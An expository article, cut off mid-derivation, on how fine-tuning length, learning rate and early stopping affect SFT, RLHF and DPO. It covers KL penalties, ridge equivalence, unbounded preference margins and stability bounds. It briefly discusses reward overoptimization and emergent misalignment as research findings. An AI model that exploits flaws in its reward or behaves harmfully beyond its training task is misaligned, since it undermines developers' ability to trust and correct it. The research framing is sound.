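# Training duration and early stopping in alignment fine-tuning

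## What does the number of fine-tuning steps control?

Alignment fine-tuning turns a pretrained language model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions and gives responses people prefer. At each training step, an optimizer computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on a batch of examples, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. One full pass over the training data is an epoch. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

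The number of fine-tuning steps affects how closely the model fits the training data. In alignment work, a longer run can also change whether the model exploits flaws in its reward, how it behaves on prompts far from the training task, and which of its earlier abilities it keeps. Early stopping means ending the run, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, before the training objective has stopped improving.

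### The training stages and their objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model trains on prompts with good example responses, and the loss is the negative log-probability it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the response, given everything before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a distribution over responses. SFT trains the model to imitate the responses in the data, so a bad response that isn't in the data never enters the loss directly.

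Reward modelling brings in comparisons. People, or another model, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick one. From these preference data a reward model learns to give any prompt and response a score $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between the two scores matters:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

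The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. If their scores are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of picking $y_w$. This rises to 73% if $y_w$ scores 1 higher and 88% if it scores 2 higher. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the most common practice is to train reward models for only one epoch to avoid overfitting. The choice of training duration therefore arises before reinforcement learning begins.

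In the reinforcement learning stage the policy writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model from which the run starts:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

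The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it has seen, and an unpenalized policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The whole training sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

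The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for $r$ expresses the reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only score differences, so the extra term cancels, and a loss on the policy itself remains:

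$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response.

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, much as one would train a classifier, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank in the wrong order.

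### KL divergence, with a small example

The penalty term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

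| Response | Before training | After training | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.376 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.104 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.069 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.203 nats |

If training continues until the probabilities are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the divergence rises to about 0.60 nats. A policy that always answered A would have a divergence of 0.69, and one that always answered C would have 1.61, because the reference policy gave C a probability of only 0.2. The divergence increases most when the policy puts probability on responses that the reference policy made unlikely. It is also asymmetric (swapping the two columns gives 0.250), so "KL distance" is a loose term. Real models have too many possible responses to list, so in practice researchers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log-ratio.

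The example also shows why the step count matters in DPO. If raters preferred A to C and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss on this pair is 0.693 before training. After the shift in the table, which cuts C to a quarter of its former probability, the loss is still 0.605. The weight on the pair's gradient has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.45, so the objective still pushes the model almost as hard as it did at the start.

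In principle, $\beta$ determines the optimal policy, and in this sense Lambert describes it as setting the KL divergence in DPO. How close a given checkpoint is to that optimum depends on the run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the divergence grew within a single epoch while $\beta$ stayed fixed.

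### Why steps alone do not measure duration

The number of steps equals the number of epochs times the number of examples, divided by the batch size. One epoch over 64,000 preference pairs is 500 steps at a batch size of 128 and 2,000 at a batch size of 32. The learning rate, which scales every update, mainly determines how much each step changes the model's weights.

Most of this work uses optimizers from the Adam family. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, showed that the learning rate roughly caps how far any one weight moves in one step. The sum of the learning rates over a run therefore roughly caps how far a weight can move from its starting value, leaving aside weight decay, which separately pulls weights towards zero. Weights usually end up much closer to where they started than this limit allows, because updates in opposite directions cancel.

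*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a recipe typical of current practice. Its SFT stage runs for one epoch at a batch size of 128, with a learning rate that rises to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ over the first tenth of training and then falls along a cosine curve. If the rate falls to zero, the learning rates over all steps add up to half of what a constant peak rate would give, so in 500 steps no weight can move by more than about 0.005. The preference stage also runs for one epoch at a batch size of 128, but its peak rate is only $5 \times 10^{-7}$ or $10^{-6}$, so this limit is 20 to 40 times lower for the same number of steps and the same schedule.

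The learning-rate schedule complicates early stopping. With the warm-up and cosine decline just described, the first half of the steps accounts for nearly four fifths of the run's summed learning rate. A checkpoint taken halfway also misses the small updates at the end that settle the weights, so it differs from the final checkpoint of a run planned at half the length.

There is no fixed rule for adjusting the other settings when the batch size changes, either. For plain stochastic gradient descent, the classic advice, from *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), is to multiply the learning rate by $k$ when the batch size is multiplied by $k$. The reasoning is that $k$ small steps then add up to one large one. This holds only while the weights have moved so little that the gradient has hardly changed, as the derivation in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*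 (2020) shows explicitly. For Adam, the research reviewed in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) favours multiplying the learning rate by the square root of $k$. But in the experiments in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), increasing the batch size from 1 to 1,024 raised the best learning rate only about threefold, where the square-root rule predicts a 32-fold increase. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) found that the best rule depended on the task and, within one task, on the target batch size. Most of this evidence comes from training models from scratch, so it is an even weaker guide to fine-tuning.

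Duration could instead be defined by training loss, so that two runs count as equally long when they fit the data equally well. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested something close to this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on a dialogue dataset at a range of learning rates, held constant after warm-up so that the schedule would not confound the comparison. At the same SFT loss, the models trained with higher learning rates scored worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the original model's. Within single updates, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the improvement in loss showed diminishing returns. Several small steps can therefore reach the same fit as one large step with less drift.

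A model trained for more steps can lose less of its earlier abilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fixed training at two epochs and varied the learning rate and batch size. When they taught a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, one run had a lower learning rate and smaller batches than the most aggressive run, and so made more updates. It scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the tool-use test, a difference of one question out of 97, but 9.27 points higher on a suite of earlier abilities. A claim that a model was "trained for too many steps" is therefore incomplete without the learning rate, the schedule and the batch size.

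### Three kinds of generalization

A fine-tuned model can generalize well in one setting and badly in another, so whether a longer run helps also depends on where the model is evaluated.

Generalization is easiest to check on new preference pairs from the same source, with the same kinds of prompts and responses and the same raters. A model that keeps improving on its training pairs while getting worse on these new pairs is overfitting in the ordinary sense. Held-out loss detects this, and classical learning theory is mostly about this case.

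The number of steps also affects the responses that the trained policy itself produces. A reward model learns from a fixed collection of text, but during reinforcement learning it has to score whatever the policy now writes. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) point out that it may give high scores to poor responses unlike any it was trained on. DPO does not query a reward model, but users still receive the policy's own samples rather than the responses in the dataset. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward on these samples rises while the gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does worse at the same task on new data. An overoptimized model has improved at the proxy, but the proxy only approximates the goal.

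Finally, alignment generalization concerns behaviour in situations that the training data did not cover, which can change independently of performance on the training task. Lambert describes a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models trained on compass directions and then had to steer by left and right. SFT cut per-step accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 1.3%, although performance under the training rule had improved. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule to 91.8%. The new situation can also be much further from the training data, as in emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow task produces harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts.

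### The curves, and when stopping early can help

Picture five curves, all plotted against the step count of one run.

| Curve | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Training objective | The loss on the training data, or the proxy reward in reinforcement learning |
| Held-out loss | The same loss on unseen examples from the same source |
| True quality | People or a strong judge model compare fresh responses from each checkpoint |
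| Unrelated behaviour | Prompts far from the training task, scored for harm or dishonesty |
| Old abilities | Tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and similar skills |

The training objective usually keeps improving for as long as training continues. Early stopping improves the model only if some other measure, such as true quality, starts to get worse while the objective is still improving. If true quality levels off at the same time as the objective and nothing else gets worse, stopping early saves little more than computing time.

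In DPO, the loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. With small values of $\beta$, which let the policy move far from the reference model, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of an epoch and then fell. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs tracked the win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate, and that higher losses went with better win rates. The paper concludes that early stopping is "not an option" because nobody can monitor the win rate during training. This conclusion is too strong, since Rafailov and colleagues measured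 the win rate at several points within the epoch, although sampling from checkpoints and judging the samples costs money. The result does show that held-out loss can't be trusted to identify the checkpoint with the best win rate.

Behaviour unrelated to the fine-tuning task has to be measured separately, and a curve that shows little change may be misleading. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested early-stopped models with prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. One model held up fairly well, but another gave misaligned answers almost as often as its fully trained version.

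Some training curves have no clear stopping point. In experiments by Rofin and colleagues, every model lost some general ability through SFT. When such a loss builds up as the model learns, stopping earlier preserves more general ability, but the model learns less from the fine-tuning data. With a lower learning rate, those models kept more general ability at the same fit to the data.

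## Why does stopping early act as regularization?

Regularization is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could, in the hope that it will do better on new data. The usual method is to add a penalty to the loss. Stopping early can have much the same effect without a penalty, because gradient descent learns some patterns far faster than others. Researchers call this implicit regularization because it comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss. For a linear model with squared loss, the effect has an exact formula.

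### Fast and slow directions

Suppose the loss is a quadratic bowl. With a suitable choice of axes, each direction in weight space has its own curvature $\lambda_i$ and its own best value $\theta_i^*$:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

In linear regression the curvature is large along directions in which the inputs vary a lot. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes each coordinate by $-\eta\lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)$, so it multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$. After $t$ steps, the model has covered this fraction of the distance from its starting weights to the target:

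$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t$$

The formula assumes that $\eta$ is below $1/\lambda$ for the largest curvature, so that no direction overshoots.

With $\eta = 0.1$, after 50 steps the model has learned about 99.5% of the target in a steep direction with $\lambda = 1$ and 5% in a shallow one with $\lambda = 0.01$. After 2,000 steps it has learned about 100% and 86%, respectively. The checkpoint at step 50 is close to what training would give if the shallow direction did not exist.

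Ridge regression gets a similar result by adding the penalty $\tfrac{k}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point. Setting the derivative to zero shows that it learns a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + k)$ of the target in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. It learns almost all of the target in directions with curvature well above $k$, and very little in those with curvature well below $k$. Gradient descent has the same crossover near $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, so the natural match is $k = 1/(\eta t)$.

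| Steps | Matching $k$ | Steep direction, gradient descent | Steep direction, ridge | Shallow direction, gradient descent | Shallow direction, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 99.5% | 83% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 100% | 99.5% | 86% | 67% |

Early stopping and ridge are close but not identical. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, studied the limit of very small steps. They proved that the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with the matching penalty, at any stopping time and for any inputs. They also showed that a stopped run exactly solves a penalized problem, provided the penalty can differ between directions. In the example, stopping at step 50 amounts to a penalty of about 0.005 on the steep direction and 0.195 on the shallow one, while ridge applies 0.2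 to both.

That difference can favour early stopping. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that early-stopped gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than ridge. Ridge, even with the best penalty, can be worse by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. The table suggests why. At step 50, ridge still shrinks the component along the steep direction by 17%, which causes a large error if most of the target lies there. Their comparison with stochastic gradient descent that sees each example once was less one-sided. On some problems, this one-pass method does much better than full-batch gradient descent, even when full-batch training stops at the best time. Many alignment runs last a single epoch, so the full-batch theory describes them only approximately.

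### Staying near the starting weights

The link between stopping and a penalty on distance also holds for other losses. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, proved that for any smooth convex loss $f$, a small enough learning rate and any comparison weights $z$,

$$\|\theta_t - z\|^2 + 2\eta t\,\big[f(\theta_t) - f(z)\big] \;\le\; \|\theta_0 - z\|^2$$

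In the proof, each step reduces the squared distance to $z$ by at least $2\eta$ times the amount by which the new loss exceeds $f(z)$. The loss never rises, so the final excess is the smallest, and the bound still holds if the final excess replaces each earlier one. Summing these bounds over the steps cancels the intermediate distances.

The stopped model has therefore nearly solved a penalized problem. Its loss plus a distance penalty with $k = 1/(2\eta t)$ is no larger than the lowest total any weights could reach with $k = 2/(\eta t)$. If the learning rate varies, the sum of the learning rates replaces $\eta t$. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights themselves. Measured from the starting point, the stopped solution and the penalized one with $k = 1/(\eta t)$ differ in direction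 by at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. These limits are loose, but they apply to every smooth convex loss.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained or SFT model, so a short run keeps the weights near that model's. The KL penalty in RLHF instead keeps the policy's responses near the reference policy's. A short run doesn't always have the same effect as the penalty, because a small change in the weights may change some responses a great deal.

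The convex theory also understates the effect of the learning rate. The formulas above imply that halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the result almost unchanged, but Rofin and colleagues found that drift in real language models depended on the learning rate even at the same loss. The sum of the learning rates over all steps is therefore an incomplete measure of how strongly a run is regularized.

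### What early stopping filters out

Whether it helps to leave the shallow directions unlearned depends on what they contain. For linear regression with noisy labels, Ali and colleagues split the expected squared error in each direction into two parts. With ordinary gradient steps, the error is

$$s^2(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t} \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\big(1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t\big)^2}{\lambda}$$

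Here $s$ is the true distance from the starting weight to the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $n$ is the number of examples. The left-hand term is the part of the target the model has not learned yet, and it shrinks with training. The right-hand term is the noise the model has fitted, and it grows. At full convergence the noise term is $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$, so it is 100 times larger in the example's shallow direction than in its steep one.

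Set $\sigma^2/n$ to 0.01 and look only at the shallow direction, where the noise term would eventually reach 1.

| True distance $s$ | Error at 50 steps | Error at 2,000 steps | Best stopping point | Error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 223 steps | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3.62 | 0.82 | 1,609 steps | 0.80 |

The 50-step checkpoint is much better than the 2,000-step one when there is little to learn in this direction, but it misses most of what there is to learn when there is a lot. A real model has a huge number of directions, each with its own best stopping point, but training stops at the same step for all of them.

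Stopping early keeps whatever the model learns quickly, which depends on the data and the model's architecture and may not be what the developers wanted. If what the model learns slowly is mostly labelling errors, stopping early prevents it from fitting them. But if the intended rule is slow to learn and a shortcut is fast, an early checkpoint has the shortcut without the rule. With preference data, favoring longer responses may be one such shortcut.

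### Preference losses without a finite minimum

Reward models and DPO use the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. Training data are separable if some setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly. Models with more parameters than training examples can usually separate their data, even when some labels are wrong. In a linear model, each doubling of the separating weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite weights minimize the loss. A squared loss does have a minimum at finite weights, so training on it converges even if it runs forever.

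A model with a single weight shows how fast the growth is. For large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-w}$. Gradient descent with small steps then follows $dw/dt = e^{-w}$, and starting from zero the solution is $w = \log(1 + t)$. The loss falls as $1/(1+t)$. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general version. On any linearly separable dataset, the weights grow as

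$$w(t) \approx \hat{w}\,\log t$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the maximum-margin direction, the one that makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible for weights of a given length. Training ten times as long cuts the loss to about a tenth and adds about 2.3 to the smallest margins.

In DPO, those margins require large changes to the policy. The DPO margin is $\beta$ times the difference between two log-ratios. To bring the loss on one pair down to 0.01, the margin has to reach 4.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the log-ratios must differ by 46 nats. By that point, training has changed the odds between the two responses by a factor of about $10^{20}$. Cutting the loss to 0.001 takes another 23 nats.

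A larger $\beta$ slows this movement but does not cap it. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, for any positive $\beta$, every minimizer of the DPO loss makes the preferred response infinitely more likely than the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. The ratio is infinite because each pair usually has only one label. If 70% of raters preferred a response and the loss averaged over all of them, the best margin would be $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. With a single label, the loss is the same as if every rater had agreed, so the best margin is infinite. On a finite dataset of this kind, only stopping or an additional penalty, such as one on the size of the weights, keeps the margin finite.

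Longer training also concentrates the updates on hard pairs, because a pair's gradient almost vanishes once its margin is large. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO becomes logistic regression on preference pairs when the model is approximated as linear around its starting weights, so the result of Soudry and colleagues applies. They then trained full-size models and tracked the gradient weight that each of 1,000 pairs accumulated. If every pair counted equally, the top tenth would hold 10% of the total.

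| Model | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% | 43.8% |

Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may fail during a long run on a large model, but these percentages come from the margins of the actual networks. The model learned from all the pairs about equally in the first epoch, but by the third, a small group had contributed about half of the total. Mislabelled pairs are likely to be among the hard ones, which is a reason to be wary of extra epochs on noisy preference data.

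### When rising held-out loss is misleading

Growing weights also distort validation loss, the signal developers most often use to decide when to stop. If the maximum-margin solution gets even one held-out example wrong, the loss on that example rises with $\log t$, because the model becomes more and more confident in the mistake. The number of mistakes can fall at the same time. Soudry and colleagues showed this with an image classifier whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise developers to watch the error rate instead of the loss.

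That advice suits a classifier, whose answers do not change when all its weights double. It is less safe for a DPO policy, because larger margins change the probabilities the model samples from. A policy could rank held-out pairs better while moving far from the reference policy.

Label noise weakens the case for long training even in classifiers. Wu and colleagues studied logistic regression with partly random labels and at least as many input dimensions as examples. With a well-chosen stopping time, the model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. If training runs to convergence, the model's expected loss on new data goes to infinity and its predicted probabilities stay wrong. For a broad class of these problems, any model that fits every training label also needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, whereas early-stopped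 gradient descent needs only polynomially many.

The two results are consistent if the image labels were mostly clean. Human preferences are closer to the noisy case, because raters often disagree. But the proof by Wu and colleagues only shows that a good stopping time exists. It doesn't give a way to find that time in practice, because the time depends on the true weights, which are unknown.

### A stopping rule computed from the data

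In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) derived a stopping time for kernel regression that needs no held-out data. Kernel regression extends linear regression to curved functions. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the model predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The similarities between all pairs of training inputs, divided by $n$, form a matrix whose eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_i$ play the same role as the curvatures above.

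Write $\eta_t$ for the sum of the learning rates up to step $t$. Rearranged, the rule is to stop just before the first step at which

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(1,\ \eta_t\hat\lambda_i) \;>\; \frac{1}{4e^2\,\eta_t}$$

The sum on the left roughly counts the directions the model has learned so far, with a partly learned direction counting as a fraction. Multiplied by $\sigma^2/n$, it measures the noise the model has absorbed. The right-hand side is proportional to a bound on what the model has yet to learn, and it falls as training goes on. Training should end when the noise exceeds it.

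Raskutti and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the squared error stays below $4/(e\,\eta_t)$ up to the stopping time, and this bound tightens with every step. After that time, the expected error is at least a quarter of the left-hand side, which can only grow. For several standard families of functions, the error at the stopping time shrinks as fast as any method can achieve as the sample size grows.

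The rule also shows how the best duration depends on the data. If the eigenvalues fall as $1/i^2$, the sum is roughly $2\sqrt{\eta_t}$, and the stopping point $\eta_t$ grows in proportion to $(n/\sigma^2)^{2/3}$. With eight times as many examples, the best total learning rate is therefore four times as large. At a fixed batch size and learning rate, the best run then has four times as many steps but half as many epochs, because each epoch has eight times as many steps. These step and epoch counts assume that small-batch steps behave like full-batch ones. Noisier labels make the best run shorter, and eight times the noise variance cuts the total learning rate to a quarter.

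In simulations with 10 to 300 examples, the rule gave lower errors than holding out half the data when there were more than 50 examples. Part of that advantage comes from training on all the data. The rule also used the correct kernel, and Raskutti and colleagues note that holding out data may be more robust when the assumed kernel is wrong.

Richer kernels, which can fit more kinds of function, have earlier stopping times. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern in large language models trained repeatedly on a fixed body of text: validation loss reaches its minimum after 21 epochs in smaller models, falling to 6 as the models get larger. Averaging several independently trained models reduced the late rise in loss and moved the minimum to a later epoch. Averaging cancels random differences between runs, so at least part of the late rise is the kind of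 variance that the theory describes.

### Extending the theory to pretrained transformers

The kernel results above start from a model that predicts zero everywhere, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) extended the theory to pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They wanted to explain why developers usually fine-tune for only two to five epochs.

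Their kernel is the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, it multiplies the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights and adds up the products. Two inputs are similar in this sense if a weight change that alters the output on one also alters it on the other. If the network is wide enough, the kernel barely changes during training, and the fine-tuned model is close to a linear function of the weight changes:

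$$f_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx f_{\text{pretrained}}(x) + \Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta f_{\text{pretrained}}(x)$$

Fine-tuning then amounts to kernel regression on the pretrained model's errors. Sun and Raskutti proved that, at the best stopping time, the mean squared distance from the true function shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/2}$ in the number of fine-tuning examples $N$, so quadrupling the data halves the bound.

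The best stopping time, in a rule taken from their earlier *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024), minimizes

$$\frac{C}{\eta t} + g(t)$$

up to a maximum number of steps. The term $C/(\eta t)$ bounds the combined error from unlearned signal and absorbed noise, and it falls with training. The term $g(t)$ bounds the error that builds up because the kernel of a real network does drift, and it never falls.

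The best run is short because the drift term grows and because the maximum number of steps depends on how far the pretrained model is from the target. If the model is already close, little signal remains and the noise outweighs it sooner. With the $1/i^2$ eigenvalues used earlier, halving that distance reduces the total learning rate at the stopping point to about 40% of its former value. This is a reason to keep runs short, but it doesn't give a specific length such as three epochs.

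Like the earlier results, the paper links early stopping to ridge regression, here with a penalty on the change in the weights. Sun and Raskutti write that the penalty equals the total learning rate, but it should be the inverse, as in the linear case, because longer training means a weaker penalty.

Sun and Raskutti's experiments used GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The theory predicts that a task needs fewer examples if its kernel eigenvalues fall quickly. If they fall as $i^{-2b}$, the error bound shrinks with the number of examples $N$ as $N^{-2b/(2b+1)}$. They estimated $b$ at 0.62 for judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews, 0.55 for recognizing paraphrases and 0.51 for deciding whether one sentence implies another. The model's accuracy followed the same order, and on the reviews it came close to its best with fewer than 500 examples.

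This is weak support for the theory. The exponents in the bound range only from about 0.51 to 0.55, which changes the predicted error by about a third at 500 examples. Judging whether a review is positive is also easier than judging implication. The experiment varied the amount of data, so it did not test the explanation for short training.

The theory's assumptions limit it further. It covers regression with squared loss, so it excludes the token-by-token loss of SFT and the logistic loss of DPO, for which the minimum may lie at infinity. It requires very wide networks and plain gradient descent, whereas most fine-tuning uses Adam. The proof also requires the pretrained weights to be close to their random initial values. This assumption fits language models poorly, because they form most of their useful internal features during pretraining.

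Nobody can compute the best stopping time for a real model. Sun and Raskutti held out part of the data in their experiments, and they recommend stopping when the validation loss has not improved for several iterations. For their regression tasks, this is a reasonable substitute. With preference losses, however, the validation loss can rise while the model's rankings are still improving, which is the problem Soudry and colleagues identified.

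## What does algorithmic stability prove about training length?

The stopping times for linear and kernel regression depend on the noise level or the true weights, which developers rarely know. Algorithmic stability gives bounds on overfitting that require neither. A training algorithm is stable if replacing any one training example and retraining barely changes the model's losses. The training loss is then a fair estimate of the loss on new data from the same source.

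### Why stability limits overfitting

Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced the standard definition, uniform stability, in 2002. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapted it to algorithms that make random choices, such as the order of the examples. Let $A(S)$ be the model that algorithm $A$ produces from a dataset $S$ of $n$ examples, and let $f(A(S); z)$ be its loss on an example $z$. The algorithm is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example,

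$$\sup_z\; \mathbb{E}_A\big[f(A(S); z) - f(A(S'); z)\big] \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The expectation averages over the algorithm's random choices, and the supremum takes the worst case over all possible test examples.

The link to overfitting takes only a few lines. Pick a training example $z_i$, draw a fresh example $z_i'$ from the same source, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the dataset with $z_i'$ in place of $z_i$. The model $A(S^{(i)})$ trained on $z_i'$, so its expected loss on $z_i'$ is an expected training loss. The model $A(S)$ never saw $z_i'$, so its expected loss there is the expected loss on new data. The two datasets differ in one example, so these losses differ by at most $\epsilon$. Averaging over all $n$ positions gives

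$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{training loss}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{loss on new data}]\,\big| \;\le\; \epsilon$$

This limits the gap between the two losses, but both can still be high. For example, an algorithm that always returns the reference policy has $\epsilon = 0$ but learns nothing.

### Two runs that differ in one example

To find $\epsilon$ for stochastic gradient descent, Hardt and colleagues compared two runs whose datasets differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights and draw examples in the same random order, one per step. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between their weights after $t$ steps and $\alpha_t$ the learning rate at step $t$. Assume that the loss on each example is convex, that its gradient has norm at most $L$, that its curvature is at most $M$, and that $\alpha_t \le 2/M$.

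With probability $1 - 1/n$, both runs draw an example they share. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the step multiplies the distance between them by $1 - \alpha_t\lambda$. That factor lies between −1 and 1, so the runs do not move apart. With probability $1/n$ they draw the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most $\alpha_t L$, possibly in opposite directions, which adds at most $2\alpha_t L$ to the distance. On average, therefore,

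$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + \frac{2L\alpha_t}{n}$$

The distance starts at zero, so after $T$ steps it is at most $2L/n$ times the sum of the learning rates. The loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, which gives

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

With $L = 1$, 10,000 examples and a constant learning rate of 0.01, the learning rates over one epoch of single-example steps add up to 100, so the bound is 0.02. After three epochs it is 0.06. If the expected training loss is then 0.30, the expected loss on new data is at most 0.36.

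For $k$ epochs at a constant learning rate $\alpha$, the bound is $2L^2\alpha k$, regardless of the dataset size $n$. Ten times as much data makes the bound ten times smaller only if the number of steps stays the same. For a given number of steps, batch size does not change the bound, because a batch of $B$ examples is $B$ times as likely to include the altered example but gives it only $1/B$ of the weight. As with the ridge-like shrinkage from early stopping, duration enters through the sum of the learning rates.

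A reward model whose score is linear in its weights meets these conditions. The logistic loss is convex and its slope is never steeper than 1, so $L$ is the largest distance between the feature vectors of two responses in a pair.

### How long should the run be?

A shorter run has a smaller gap but a higher training loss. Hardt and colleagues combined the two effects for a model that averages its weights over the run. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting weights to those with the lowest training loss. The expected loss on new data then exceeds the expected lowest training loss by at most

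$$\frac{D^2}{2\alpha T} + \frac{L^2\alpha}{2} + \frac{L^2\alpha T}{n}$$

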